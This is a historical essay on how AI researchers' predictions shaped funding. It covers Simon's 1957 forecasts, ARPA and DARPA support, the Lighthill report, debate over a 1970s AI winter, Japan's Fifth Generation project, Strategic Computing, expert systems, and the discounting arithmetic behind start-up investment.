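Herbert Simon did set a date for his predictions to come true. He gave the talk on 14 November 1957 in Pittsburgh, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. Operations research uses mathematics to improve decisions such as factory schedules. The journal *Operations Research* printed the talk as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes it at length.

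Simon told his audience that their methods worked on problems that people could state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most executive decisions are not like that. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy has to find the right words, and nobody has a formula for a good school system. Simon and Allen Newell believed they had found a way to tackle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but are not guaranteed to. Their main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few".

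Then he made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. He added that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. This last claim is by far the largest, and the only prediction without a date.

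The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in the same journal. His *Letter to the Editor* (1958) advises anyone who wants to be a prophet with honour in his own time and country: "Never make negative predictions." Garvey quotes his verdict that the talk was "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell's *Reply* (1958) summarises his charges as being that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. They answered that responsible scientists had a duty to tell people what was coming. They wrote that they wanted some of society's intellectual leaders to concern themselves with developments "only a decade off".

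Garvey treats the predictions as promises, but by this account they were also warnings. A researcher who sincerely thinks the world should pay attention to his subject will also be glad if some of that attention goes to his laboratory. Bellman's quip was about incentives, and until 1967 neither side could settle how those incentives had affected the forecast.

When 1967 came, no computer was close to the chess title. IBM's Deep Blue first beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, using far more powerful hardware than the Dartmouth four had thought nearly sufficient. As early as August 1968, The Spectator's *The brain game* listed the missed chess forecast among the "overlarge claims" by researchers that had helped turn critics against the field.

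Simon never retracted his predictions. In 1998 a philosopher asked him for the source of the one about chess (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). Simon replied that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again in the same position, for the same reasons. He added, "(Some people never seem to learn.)" The predicted dates were wrong, but he had a better case if the aim was to get important people to look at AI, as he and Newell had told Bellman.

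### Why ARPA paid

Garvey thinks the predictions worked best on ARPA, the research agency the US Department of Defense set up in 1958. He writes that they led the agency to pay close attention to AI and to fund Simon, Newell and others at unprecedented levels for the next decade. The Operations Research Society had deep ties to the military, so the right people may well have heard about the talk.

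The dates only loosely fit the idea that predictions won AI its money. ARPA existed because the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, Sputnik, about six weeks before Simon spoke. Its large spending on AI began in 1962, more than four years after his speech, when it opened its computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office. Simon and Newell also had military money before they made any predictions. The Air Force paid for nearly all of the work on the Logic Theorist through RAND, the research organisation where Newell worked, and the Air Force and the Navy remained the main funders of their group at the Carnegie Institute of Technology until the early 1960s. Newell wrote in 1984 that nothing like ARPA's support "had been in our wildest imaginings" beforehand, which suggests that the predictions were not a successful campaign for it.

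In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), a column in *Communications of the ACM*, Haigh instead attributes early AI's funding to plentiful military money and good connections. Military agencies supplied about 80% of federal research and development money in the 1950s and paid for most early computing. AI received a small share. ARPA supported well-connected research groups without competitive review or commitments to particular results. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT and gave it a great deal of money. He then returned to MIT to run the ARPA-funded Project MAC, and later went back to ARPA for a second term. According to the National Research Council, about a third of Project MAC's $2.3 million a year went to AI research, with few specific objectives. Haigh sees the founders of AI as clever people who diverted "a few buckets of money" from a flood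 of Cold War spending to their own obsessions.

Licklider's writing is the best evidence of whether ARPA believed the forecasts, because he ran its AI funding and had published a forecast himself. His 1960 paper, which Muehlhauser quotes, cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider was interested in people and computers working together in the meantime. He allowed about five years to develop such partnerships and fifteen to use them, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". So two years before he began funding AI, he had cited a date much later than Simon's and put little trust even in that. In 1964 he justified AI to ARPA as a key to advanced command-and-control systems, a military use unrelated to Simon's forecast about chess in 1967.

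ARPA also paid for computer graphics and for timesharing, in which many users share one computer, in the same informal style. Researchers in those fields made optimistic predictions too, but none of them needed to promise a machine with a human range of thought. The distribution of money within AI also counts against Garvey's account. Haigh says that most of ARPA's AI money went to MIT and Stanford, the laboratories of Minsky and McCarthy, and that Carnegie was not at first funded on the same scale. If the 1957 talk had won ARPA's money, we would expect the two men who gave it to have been among the main recipients from the start. But the National Research Council counts Carnegie among the early centres, and Carnegie's research grew a lot after 1962, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

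IBM heard much the same predictions as AI's funders but turned against the field. It had employed Rochester, sent people to Dartmouth and let Arthur Samuel write a program that learned to play checkers. Yet an internal report around 1960 came out strongly against broad support for AI, and McCarthy says the company was "intolerant" of the subject from 1959 until about 1983. If predictions alone had persuaded funders, they should have had some effect on a rich company whose staff had helped to start the field.

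Haigh's account is compatible with a weaker version of Garvey's claim. Haigh writes that the same hype that gave AI a high profile with its military sponsors also made it a topic of public debate. Garvey traces part of the American argument over automation in 1964 to this hype. Haigh adds that because AI had no products to sell, its health depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. A general promise of thinking machines probably helped AI keep its ARPA funding, but we have no evidence that predictions with ten-year deadlines did.

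### The next proposal

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known explanation of how optimism led to funding cuts, and Garvey takes it from Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI. According to Moravec, the researchers' first promises to ARPA were much too optimistic, and their results fell well short. When they applied again, they felt they could not promise less than before, "so they promised more". Eventually ARPA decided it had been fooled and, to teach some of them a lesson, cut contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing.

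An applicant who offers less than last time, for the same money, admits that the last proposal was wrong. A smaller promise is safer in the long run, but it hurts the applicant immediately, while a bigger one does so only when the next results are due. If colleagues at another university are still promising the bigger thing, the honest applicant also looks weaker. In van Lente's cycle of promises and requirements, researchers and funders can narrow a promise after disappointing results, but Moravec describes a field where people believed they could no longer do so.

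It is harder to say when this escalation happened. Haigh describes ARPA's early grants as having no promised deliverables, and such grants give a researcher little to escalate from. Some of the founders' claims also left little room to grow. Moravec himself wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Simon's public forecasts did grow. In 1960 he put a date on what had been a "visible future" in 1957, saying that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations". But none of his 1957 predictions had yet reached its deadline, so he was not covering for a failure. Growing confidence, or a taste for striking sentences, explains the change better.

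Moravec's account fits the years after 1969, when ARPA changed how it gave out money. Lawrence Roberts became director of the computing office and set up a formal AI programme with its own budget line. Officials now had to defend the programme's budget to the Pentagon and Congress, and they began to ask for interim reports and tangible results. Under those conditions, a missed promise would have consequences, and researchers would have to explain it away in their next proposal.

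Researchers sometimes promised less than a funder wanted. In 1971 Roberts started a programme to build computers that understood continuous speech from any speaker, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisory board, which included Newell and Licklider, talked him down to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Newell had co-signed a prediction that a computer would be chess champion by 1967, but he was much more careful about a target that somebody would test five years later. ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years and expected to pay for five more.

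Carnegie Mellon's program, Harpy, came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had worked out in advance exactly how to run the tests, people argued about the results, and some ARPA managers judged the programme a failure. ARPA ended it without the second five years. Licklider said later that it had met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it". So ARPA stopped funding researchers who had made modest promises and arguably kept them. Others thought speech recognition was ahead of its time, and Licklider partly agreed. IBM continued the work, and two researchers who had trained at Carnegie Mellon during the programme later founded Dragon Systems, which sold one of the leading dictation programs of the 1990s.

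### Where the money did stop

Machine translation is the clearest case of a field losing its money because of failure. Military sponsors had funded it early and generously. In 1966 ALPAC, a panel of scientists that the CIA, the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation had jointly sponsored, concluded that nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which Muehlhauser cites, says that the US government then cancelled all its translation projects. Haigh says more cautiously that the funding dried up.

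Two things limit what this case can prove. First, the disappointment with translation did not spread to the rest of AI. ARPA had raised Stanford's allocation in 1965, and in the year of the ALPAC report another centre opened at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which soon began building the robot Shakey. Translation was probably easier to judge than intelligence, because an agency that wants Russian papers in English can compare a program's output with a translator's. Second, ALPAC's forecast was partly self-fulfilling. Once the money had gone, few Americans were left to make machine translation work soon, whatever its prospects in 1966.

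Research on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on nerve cells, also lost its funding. Russell and Norvig blame a 1969 book in which Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks could not do certain things. Minsky and Papert were leading figures in a rival school of AI, and they had shown funders the limits of these networks through a mathematical result, not a missed deadline.

In 1973 Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no expertise in AI, reported on the field to Britain's Science Research Council. He approved of practical work on industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain. He opposed funding the ambitious attempt to join the two in a new science of machine intelligence, and he was especially critical of robotics. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government used the report to end support for AI in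 all but two universities.

The Lighthill report is an ambiguous example of funders responding to failed predictions. According to Haigh, the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. If so, the report served a decision the council was already inclined to make. Haigh also passes on a reading by the historian Jon Agar in which the predictions played a less direct part. AI researchers had blurred the line between particular programs and intelligence in general, which let them present a narrow success as progress towards a vast goal. Lighthill attacked that link. If a program for a narrow task is not evidence of progress towards general intelligence, then most of what the field had achieved was good engineering or good psychology, and it did not support the larger promise. On this view, the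 way researchers made promises left them vulnerable, whether or not they had missed any particular date.

Sources disagree about whether the report had an effect in the United States. The National Research Council says that it raised doubts in Washington and led the Department of Defense to convene its own panel, and that money then moved from robotics to research with a definite military mission. That hurt SRI, which had committed heavily to robots. But the AI researcher Saul Amarel said the report "didn't affect this country", and Haigh thinks it unclear how, or even whether, an attack on one controversial British laboratory reduced funding elsewhere.

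American funders had a stronger reason to change course, unrelated to AI's record. During the Vietnam War, many people worried that the military had too much power over universities. Congress responded with the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Department of Defense from supporting basic research without a "direct and apparent" use in specific military functions. The National Research Council cites the statute by number and dates it to 19 November 1969, while Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973 and links it to ARPA becoming DARPA. If the earlier date is right, the pressure for military relevance began four years before Lighthill's report. The law applied equally to physics and mathematics, and it would have restricted ARPA's laboratories even if all of Simon's predictions had come true. But it did make AI's record matter more, because members of Congress now had grounds to ask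 why the Pentagon was paying for research on chess and checkers.

### Did the field shrink?

The size of the American cuts is also in doubt. Moravec spoke of contracts falling to almost nothing, but the National Research Council says that the flow of ARPA's AI money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". Both accounts could be true if the cuts fell on particular projects and on places outside the top three, as they did on robotics at SRI. Neither source is ideal. Moravec was speaking from memory, and the council relied on published accounts and interviews with the heads of AI centres, and hardly used the agencies' own files. The council also uses its history to argue for federal research funding, which gives it a reason to describe past support as steady and patient.

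Haigh goes further and argues that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s. He looked for measures of the whole field instead of its famous laboratories, and found two. One is membership in SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing.

| | 1969 | 1973 | Mid-1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGART members | about 620 | 1,241 | 3,500 |

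The years between the second and third figures are supposedly the worst of the winter. From 1969 to 1978 the ACM grew by less than half, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. Haigh also measured how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in Google's collection of English books. Its frequency stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most histories call a golden age, and then rose steadily from 1970 to 1980. Conferences grew too, and nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international one in 1977.

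These figures measure interest in AI, but a winter is also supposed to be a shortage of money. Joining an interest group costs little. If three times as many people were competing for roughly the same grants, a typical researcher could have felt poorer every year while the field expanded. The books that mention AI include several that attack it. American membership figures also don't show what happened in Edinburgh. Haigh calls his work a first step and would also like to see counts of students, researchers and publications.

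The best evidence on funding does not support a 1970s AI winter either. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who led work at SRI and later wrote a history of the field, dates its "boomtimes" from about 1975. He grants that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report made basic research harder to fund, but says that the hope of useful applications kept up overall support from government and industry. Danny Hillis, later a well-known computer designer, remembered "explosive growth" at the MIT laboratory in 1974, though the problems were looking harder by the time he joined it as a graduate student a few years later. Historians also disagree about when the bad period began. Russell and Norvig start their "dose of reality" in 1966, others start the winter in 1973 or 1974, and Haigh suspects that the familiar dates of 1974 to 1980 owe more to online summaries than to scholarship.

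Muehlhauser found that expectations did fall after about 1973. Haigh thinks the rest of the legend comes from the particular people who were disappointed. ARPA had informally awarded its big contracts to very few places, and the people there gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's who had moved to Stanford, was one of them and remembered the cuts as the "end of Eden".

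## How did a forecast about Japan bring public money back in the 1980s?

After the funding cuts of the 1970s, Feigenbaum had expert systems to offer. He thought his teachers had been wrong to look for a general method of reasoning, because programs mostly needed specialist knowledge. But funders had heard AI researchers' promises before. Garvey argues that Feigenbaum overcame this problem by claiming that the United States was in a race with Japan. Officials who no longer believed that Americans would soon build intelligent machines might still worry that the Japanese would.

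### What Japan planned

In 1979 a committee of Japanese academics and company engineers began a two-year study of the computers their country would want in the 1990s. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which many people credited with Japan's postwar growth, organised the project. The committee called these machines the fifth generation. Its *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), published by JIPDEC, a non-profit body that promoted the computer industry, begins with Japan's social problems. The committee wanted to raise productivity in farming, fishing, distribution and public services, to save energy, to care for a rapidly ageing population, and to earn a living from knowledge in a country short of land, food and oil.

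Users would talk to the new machines in ordinary language or show them pictures. The machines would draw on specialist knowledge, learn, make inferences, and write programs from a description of what somebody wanted. They would also translate between languages, which the committee hoped would reduce misunderstandings between nations. In its official summary, JIPDEC (1982) forecast that the machines' intelligence would approach a human being's. The committee hoped for these advances in about ten years, and MITI planned a ten-year project with a budget of $500 million.

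The committee also wrote that Japan no longer needed to chase more developed countries and should aim to lead, and that the project would give the country "a means of bargaining power".

### From leadership to domination

MITI's planners had consulted Feigenbaum, and he gave an invited talk when they presented the project in Tokyo in October 1981. He praised its prospects and called for more international collaboration. As soon as he got home, he began visiting American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it.

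He made the case at length in *The Fifth Generation* (1983), written with Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI. They argued that knowledge would matter more than raw materials in the coming economy. Japan had few raw materials, so they thought it had to dominate the computer industry and build a knowledge industry on top of it. They saw its AI project as an attempt to become "the dominant industrial power in the world", and warned that Americans risked ending up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted a large American project in response and called it essential to national defence.

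They took some of this from the Japanese. The committee had described information as a resource comparable to food and energy, and it wanted Japan to lead. But it had written about international cooperation as well as competition, and it had no plan to dominate anyone. Foreign competitors had some reason to take notice, because a government that wants leadership and bargaining power expects its research to bring economic returns eventually. Garvey therefore goes a little too far in saying that the project was no threat, on the grounds that MITI had organised it around basic research and planned no commercial products.

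The book's weaker step was to treat a Japanese plan as a likely success. Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, attacked this step in the *New York Review of Books* in October 1983. He agreed that the Japanese were making a very ambitious claim. But he pointed out that leaders of American AI, by whom he meant Simon and Newell, had described nearly the same abilities as close at hand a quarter of a century earlier. If their predictions had been no reason to expect thinking machines in the 1960s, a similar Japanese report was little reason to expect them in the 1990s.

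Weizenbaum's argument would have done more damage to a researcher's promise to build something, because the funder could have asked how earlier projects turned out. Feigenbaum was describing what the Japanese would build, so he could point to their budget and didn't have to answer for the record of American AI.

He also stood to gain. DARPA, as ARPA was now called, had funded his work for years, and *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's later column for *Communications of the ACM*, says that he co-founded three companies. His speeches did not strictly contradict each other, since one can both admire and fear a rival's plan, but he recommended working together when he spoke in Tokyo and a competing project when he spoke at home.

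### Four answers to one project

American companies, the American government, Britain and the European Community all launched large computing programmes within about two years. Garvey gives the budgets of the Japanese and European programmes, and *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives the American figures.

| Programme | Who ran it | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japanese government | $500 million planned over ten years |
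| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) | American companies | $300 million over about eight years |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | DARPA | $1 billion extra, 1983 to 1993 |
| Alvey | British government | $500 million |
| ESPRIT | European Community | $1.5 billion over five years |

The responses to Japan's project cost more than six times as much as the project itself, but not all of the money went to AI. MCC, for example, also worked on computer-aided design and better ways to package chips.

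MCC and Strategic Computing were both under way before 1983, although Garvey writes that they followed within months of Feigenbaum's book. Early in 1982, William Norris, the chairman of the computer company Control Data, gathered eighteen industry leaders in Florida to discuss a joint research company. He was responding partly to Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory. Dertouzos had heard about the Japanese plan, "got on the horn and started screaming", and written to the heads of computer companies. So alarm about Japan helped to create MCC, but Feigenbaum was not the only person raising it.

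MCC's members paid for its research, and many were wary of taking government money. Congress helped by limiting the damages that joint research ventures could face under antitrust law. Haigh reports that Cyc, MCC's attempt to write down everyday knowledge, received more than $500 million. Roland and Shiman give a lower total for the whole consortium, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

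Garvey also says that the size of the American programme inspired ESPRIT. But DARPA finished its plan only on 28 October 1983, and the magazine article he cites for ESPRIT's budget appeared that November, which left little time for the American plan to influence ESPRIT. The Europeans were more probably reacting directly to Japan, and to a belief, described by Haigh, that computers were about to replace manufacturing as the source of national success. An American seminar paper from the 1980s, posted by the Nautilus Institute (2012), says that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing the world's attention to advanced computing. For Britain, Alvey was also a reversal after the Lighthill report.

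### Did Japan cause the American programme?

Roland and Shiman's history is the best evidence here. DARPA commissioned it but later withdrew its funding, and they never got full access to the agency's records, though former officials gave them papers they had kept at home. They trace the programme to Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, who suggested it to the agency's new director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981. Kahn thought that microelectronics, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that low funding in the 1970s had left good researchers with too little to do. Roland and Shiman call it a coincidence that the Japanese were unveiling their project at the same time.

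Cooper concluded that the Japanese mainly wanted machine translation, had chosen the wrong technical path and posed no major threat. He also saw that they could be very useful to him in Congress.

DARPA's stated reasons for the programme changed from draft to draft. In September 1982 Kahn justified the spending by citing competition with Japan, which he said planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. The May 1983 draft cited the Soviet Union instead. The executive summary of the final plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), does not mention Japan, although the subtitle, "New-Generation Computing Technology", echoes the Japanese name. The core of the programme remained microelectronics, computer design and AI throughout, so the stated reasons probably did not produce it.

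Japan mattered much more in Congress. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Battista reminded him of what Japan had done to the American car industry and urged DARPA to spend substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year. Feigenbaum told another House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable" and recommended DARPA as one of the institutions that could respond. Cooper later said, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", and added that he had gone to Japan to collect material for the argument. President Reagan signed the funding into law in December 1983.

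Battista's complaint, which dates from 1983, suggests that Cooper, DARPA's director, really wasn't worried about the Japanese project then. His confession alone would be weaker evidence. Garvey notes that after the project disappointed, many Americans claimed that they had always seen through it, and Cooper could have been one of them. Richard DeLauer, Cooper's boss at the Pentagon, did take the project seriously, and so did Dertouzos.

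The race claim therefore seems to have helped sell a programme that Kahn wanted anyway, at a time when Reagan was rapidly increasing defence spending. It may not have increased the budget request, since DARPA still asked for $50 million for the first year in its October plan. In an interview that Garvey cites, Feigenbaum said his book got congressional staff behind the programme and "definitely helped sell that project".

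### What the money had to buy

Fear of Japan could persuade Congress to spend money on computing, but it gave the armed forces no idea what they would get. Cooper wanted the plan to include military products and dates. Kahn thought this made no sense for basic research, and compared it to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark what they were going to find. Cooper got his way, and the final plan offered a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

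To get the dates, Kahn asked specialists, most of them researchers DARPA already funded, where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough money. He told them to be ambitious but realistic. So the people who forecast the progress were largely the people who would receive the grants, and their forecasts assumed that the grants would come. In a 1983 draft, Kahn set a goal of recognizing 10,000 spoken words in an office. DARPA's advisers had persuaded the agency to lower a 10,000-word goal in 1971. The claim of a race with Japan got researchers a hearing, but they then had to make promises again, this time with dates, whereas Garvey describes threats replacing promises.

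Most of those promises depended on expert systems, which were also a booming business. Feigenbaum's group at Stanford had built Mycin, a program that diagnosed blood infections. They then removed the medical knowledge and kept the reasoning part, so that others could add rules from a different field. A "knowledge engineer" would interview a specialist, write down rules, run them on test cases, trace each mistake to the rules behind it, and ask the specialist for a correction. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred good rules were enough to match the specialist.

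The most famous commercial example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the computer manufacturer DEC. It worked out which parts a customer's order needed, which had previously involved a long review. The first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups sold tools and services to companies that wanted the same result, and Peter Hart, who founded one of these start-ups, remembered about one new one appearing each week.

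Anyone forecasting that other companies would get such results had to assume that their specialists could put what they knew into rules, and that the rules would need little attention afterwards. DARPA's planners also assumed that much larger systems would work like small ones. Expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. The planners estimated that the self-driving vehicle would need about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second, and that the naval system would need 20,000 rules. They set milestones for making the computers fast enough, but faster computers would help only if the method was sound.

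Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, who both had long experience of large computer projects, doubted DARPA's programme. Brooks had led the development of software for IBM's System 360 computers, and Everett had played a key part in building SAGE, an American air-defence system. They sat on a Pentagon advisory panel on military uses of the new computers, led by Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who had helped Feigenbaum build the first expert system. The panel's report, published in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money, was generally favourable. Brooks and Everett dissented because they thought AI was less ready than DARPA believed, and Brooks feared that the programme would waste a generation of bright young scientists.

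Other critics may even have helped DARPA. A new group called Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility attacked the programme for leading to "killer robots". According to Roland and Shiman, officers in the Pentagon liked the sound of that, and the group's opposition made the programme more credible there.

### The warning in Austin

The best-known warning about the boom came from an AI researcher, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who designed XCON). He introduced a panel discussion at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The association's magazine printed the discussion as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), *The Dark Ages of AI*. McDermott described "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years, then sketched a worst case for the next five. The self-driving vehicles would fail to roll, Strategic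 Computing would collapse, and the Japanese government would give up on computing. Every start-up would fail, and the big companies would lose interest. Nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would rush to rename their projects. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter".

He called the scenario unlikely, and a milder version too, but thought researchers should prevent it "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

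The other speakers disagreed about who might cause the winter. Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought newspapers were irrelevant and the danger was big business. Large companies were setting up AI groups whose members had read a book or two. He predicted that when these groups disappointed them, the companies' presidents would complain to top Defense Department officials. John McDermott thought disappointed customers would become better informed. Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI projects at DARPA, expected failures and a shakeout among the companies, but also enough successes to keep the government interested. When somebody in the audience asked whether DARPA might drop this programme as it had dropped speech research in the 1970s, he said there was no chance.

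The warning had little effect, partly because the man who gave it told his audience not to expect the disaster. His remedy also required researchers to give something up for the good of the field, while they were under the same pressure to exaggerate that Moravec had described. A researcher who made modest claims would still suffer in the crash if everyone else went on exaggerating.

The speakers had reasons to carry on. Schank had just started a company. He admitted that a colleague had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much, and he now thought the colleague had been right. Ohlander worked for DARPA, the agency that was paying. Another DARPA official had told Schank that the agency had more research money than there were researchers to spend it, so somebody was going to take it.

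Most of the people whose expectations needed lowering were in boardrooms and congressional offices, not at the panel. One man from a large company told the panel that his group had stopped saying "AI" and was replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems", which he called managing expectations. This was a small, early case of the renaming that McDermott had described as a symptom of an AI winter.

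### The winter

DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Haigh says that its speech research was going well but that other parts of Strategic Computing had disappointed. Budgets were also tighter after Congress passed a deficit-cutting law in 1985, so technical failure was only part of the explanation. The agency's leaders moved their computer research towards "high performance computing", meaning very fast numerical calculation rather than machines that reason, and this new programme largely absorbed Strategic Computing.

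Expert systems failed commercially because companies that bought them to do without expensive specialists had to hire new specialists to maintain the rules, which the sellers had not forecast. By 1989 DEC, the industry's model customer, had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems and the infrastructure behind them. Few other firms could afford that, especially as the boom had driven up AI salaries. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, another ambitious idea that university-linked start-ups turned into products at about the same time. The database start-ups thrived, and one became Oracle.

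In Japan the project ran for its full ten years. In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that it was "fizzling to a close", in an article reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The government had spent $400 million, had missed many of its goals, and was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The researchers had kept to an approach that looked sensible in 1982, while the computer industry had moved in another direction. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, remarked that critics who had once called it reckless now complained that it had failed to reach such grand goals.

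Haigh overstates slightly when he writes that McDermott's apocalypse took place just as described. The Japanese government didn't get out of computing. It was already starting another research programme, and JIPDEC (1993) planned two more years of work to spread the project's results. DARPA didn't stop paying for computer research either. Haigh's evidence for a long winter is that by 2010 English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. Like his figures for the 1970s, this measures interest rather than money, and he points out that South Korean funding and publications kept rising in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

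The race claim proved less accurate than the warning. Japan did not take over the world's computer industry with AI, and its economy slumped in the early 1990s. Cooper and Kahn had privately thought the Japanese were behind and on the wrong path, and they were right.

### What counted as success

Garvey, who sees the same dynamic in today's race claims about China, complains that Americans called the Japanese project a failure but did not hold their own programmes to the same standard. He quotes somebody at a conference as typical of the American attitude: "Strategic Computing is already a success. We've got the money."

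The remark comes from Roland and Shiman, who date it to 1985, when the programme was barely two years old. They use it to illustrate one of many views of Strategic Computing's purpose, and one conference guest's view can't represent the rest. Others thought it was an AI programme, a supercomputing programme, an answer to Japan or a source of weapons, and Cooper had let each audience believe what it liked. Roland and Shiman are also a counterexample to Garvey's complaint, since they conclude plainly that the programme never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised.

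In 1985, people could see whether the grants had arrived, years before they could check a ten-year forecast. A laboratory that had hired students and bought machines by then would keep much of the benefit whatever happened to the vehicle.

Some of the technology also outlasted the forecasts that had attracted its funding. DARPA's money for the vehicle supported Navlab, a Carnegie Mellon project that Haigh calls an important foundation for later self-driving research. Cyc moved to a private company in 1994, as MCC was falling apart, and that company still develops it and sells licences. It now has 30 million rules, far more than the few hundred Feigenbaum thought an expert needed. The *Times* estimated that the Japanese project had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science.

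## How do predictions help AI companies raise money?

DARPA's researchers put dates in their plan because the agency's director needed something to show Congress. Private investors have a different reason to want a date for a machine's arrival. They could earn a return elsewhere while they wait, so a later payoff is worth less to them now.

### What a date is worth

Suppose an AI project costs $1 billion today and has an expected payoff of $4 billion. The $4 billion is an average over the possible outcomes, so it might be a one-in-ten chance of $40 billion. The investor requires a return of 20% a year because the project is risky. At that rate a dollar grows to about $2.49 in five years and $6.19 in ten, so the investor calculates what the payoff is worth today by dividing it by 2.49 if it will arrive in five years and by 6.19 if it will arrive in ten.

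| Years until the payoff | Worth today | Gain or loss after the $1 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.61 billion | $0.61 billion gain |
| 7 | $1.12 billion | $0.12 billion gain |
| 8 | $0.93 billion | $0.07 billion loss |
| 10 | $0.65 billion | $0.35 billion loss |

The predicted date alone can decide whether an investor should fund a project. Predicting a payoff in five years instead of ten can raise the project's present value as much as making the payoff two and a half times as large. The date is also harder to check than the payoff, because an investor can compare the payoff with the size of existing markets but has little to compare the date with when nobody has built the machine.

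Investors can trade off how soon a success comes against how likely it is. If they require a 20% annual return, a 20% chance of success in five years is worth about as much as a 50% chance of the same success in ten. An investor can therefore sensibly back a forecast that will probably fail, and its failure doesn't show that anybody fooled the investor. But a founder who honestly expects to need ten years has to compete for money with one who offers a small chance of success in five.

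Dates matter much less to a patient funder. For a government that can borrow at 4% a year, $4 billion in ten years is worth $2.70 billion today, so the project is easily worth funding.

### Do bold visions win funding?

The arithmetic assumes that investors believe what founders tell them. The best measurement of whether bold talk attracts money comes from *Do Disruptive Visions Pay Off?* (van Balen, Tarakci and Sood, 2019). The study used a random sample of Israeli start-ups from 2013 to 2016, which came to 918 after removing those with missing data. Each had a statement on a website where investors look for companies. Two graduate assistants independently marked whether each statement promised drastic change, whether it contrasted the future with a deficient present, and whether it proposed a completely different way of doing an existing job. The researchers added up the marks to score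 how disruptive each vision was.

A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 22% higher odds of getting a first round of funding, but 24% less money in that round. For a typical start-up, that meant $87,000 less in a seed round, the earliest kind, and $361,000 less in the larger round that usually follows.

Only 14.8% of the start-ups had received any investment, so 22% higher odds would raise a typical start-up's chance to about 17.5%. That increase doesn't make up for the smaller sum, so a founder with the bolder vision should expect roughly 10% less money overall.

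Van Balen and colleagues treat an early investment as an option, a small stake that gives the investor the right to put in more later, when the prospects are clearer. They argue that a disruptive vision makes investors more likely to fund a venture, because the possible return looks enormous, but also leads them to invest less, because the outcome looks less certain. They found the same pattern in a randomised online experiment, which had 253 participants according to the Rotterdam School of Management. Disruptive visions improved the chance of funding in the experiment because participants hoped for extraordinary returns.

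The finding about the amount raised is weaker. It rests on the roughly 136 start-ups that received money, and the correlation between vision and amount became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the companies. Founders' claims about past achievements, which the researchers scored separately, were associated with both a better chance of funding and more money. The researchers also measured how drastic a vision was but not how soon the founder expected it to come true, so the study can't test how predicted dates affect funding.

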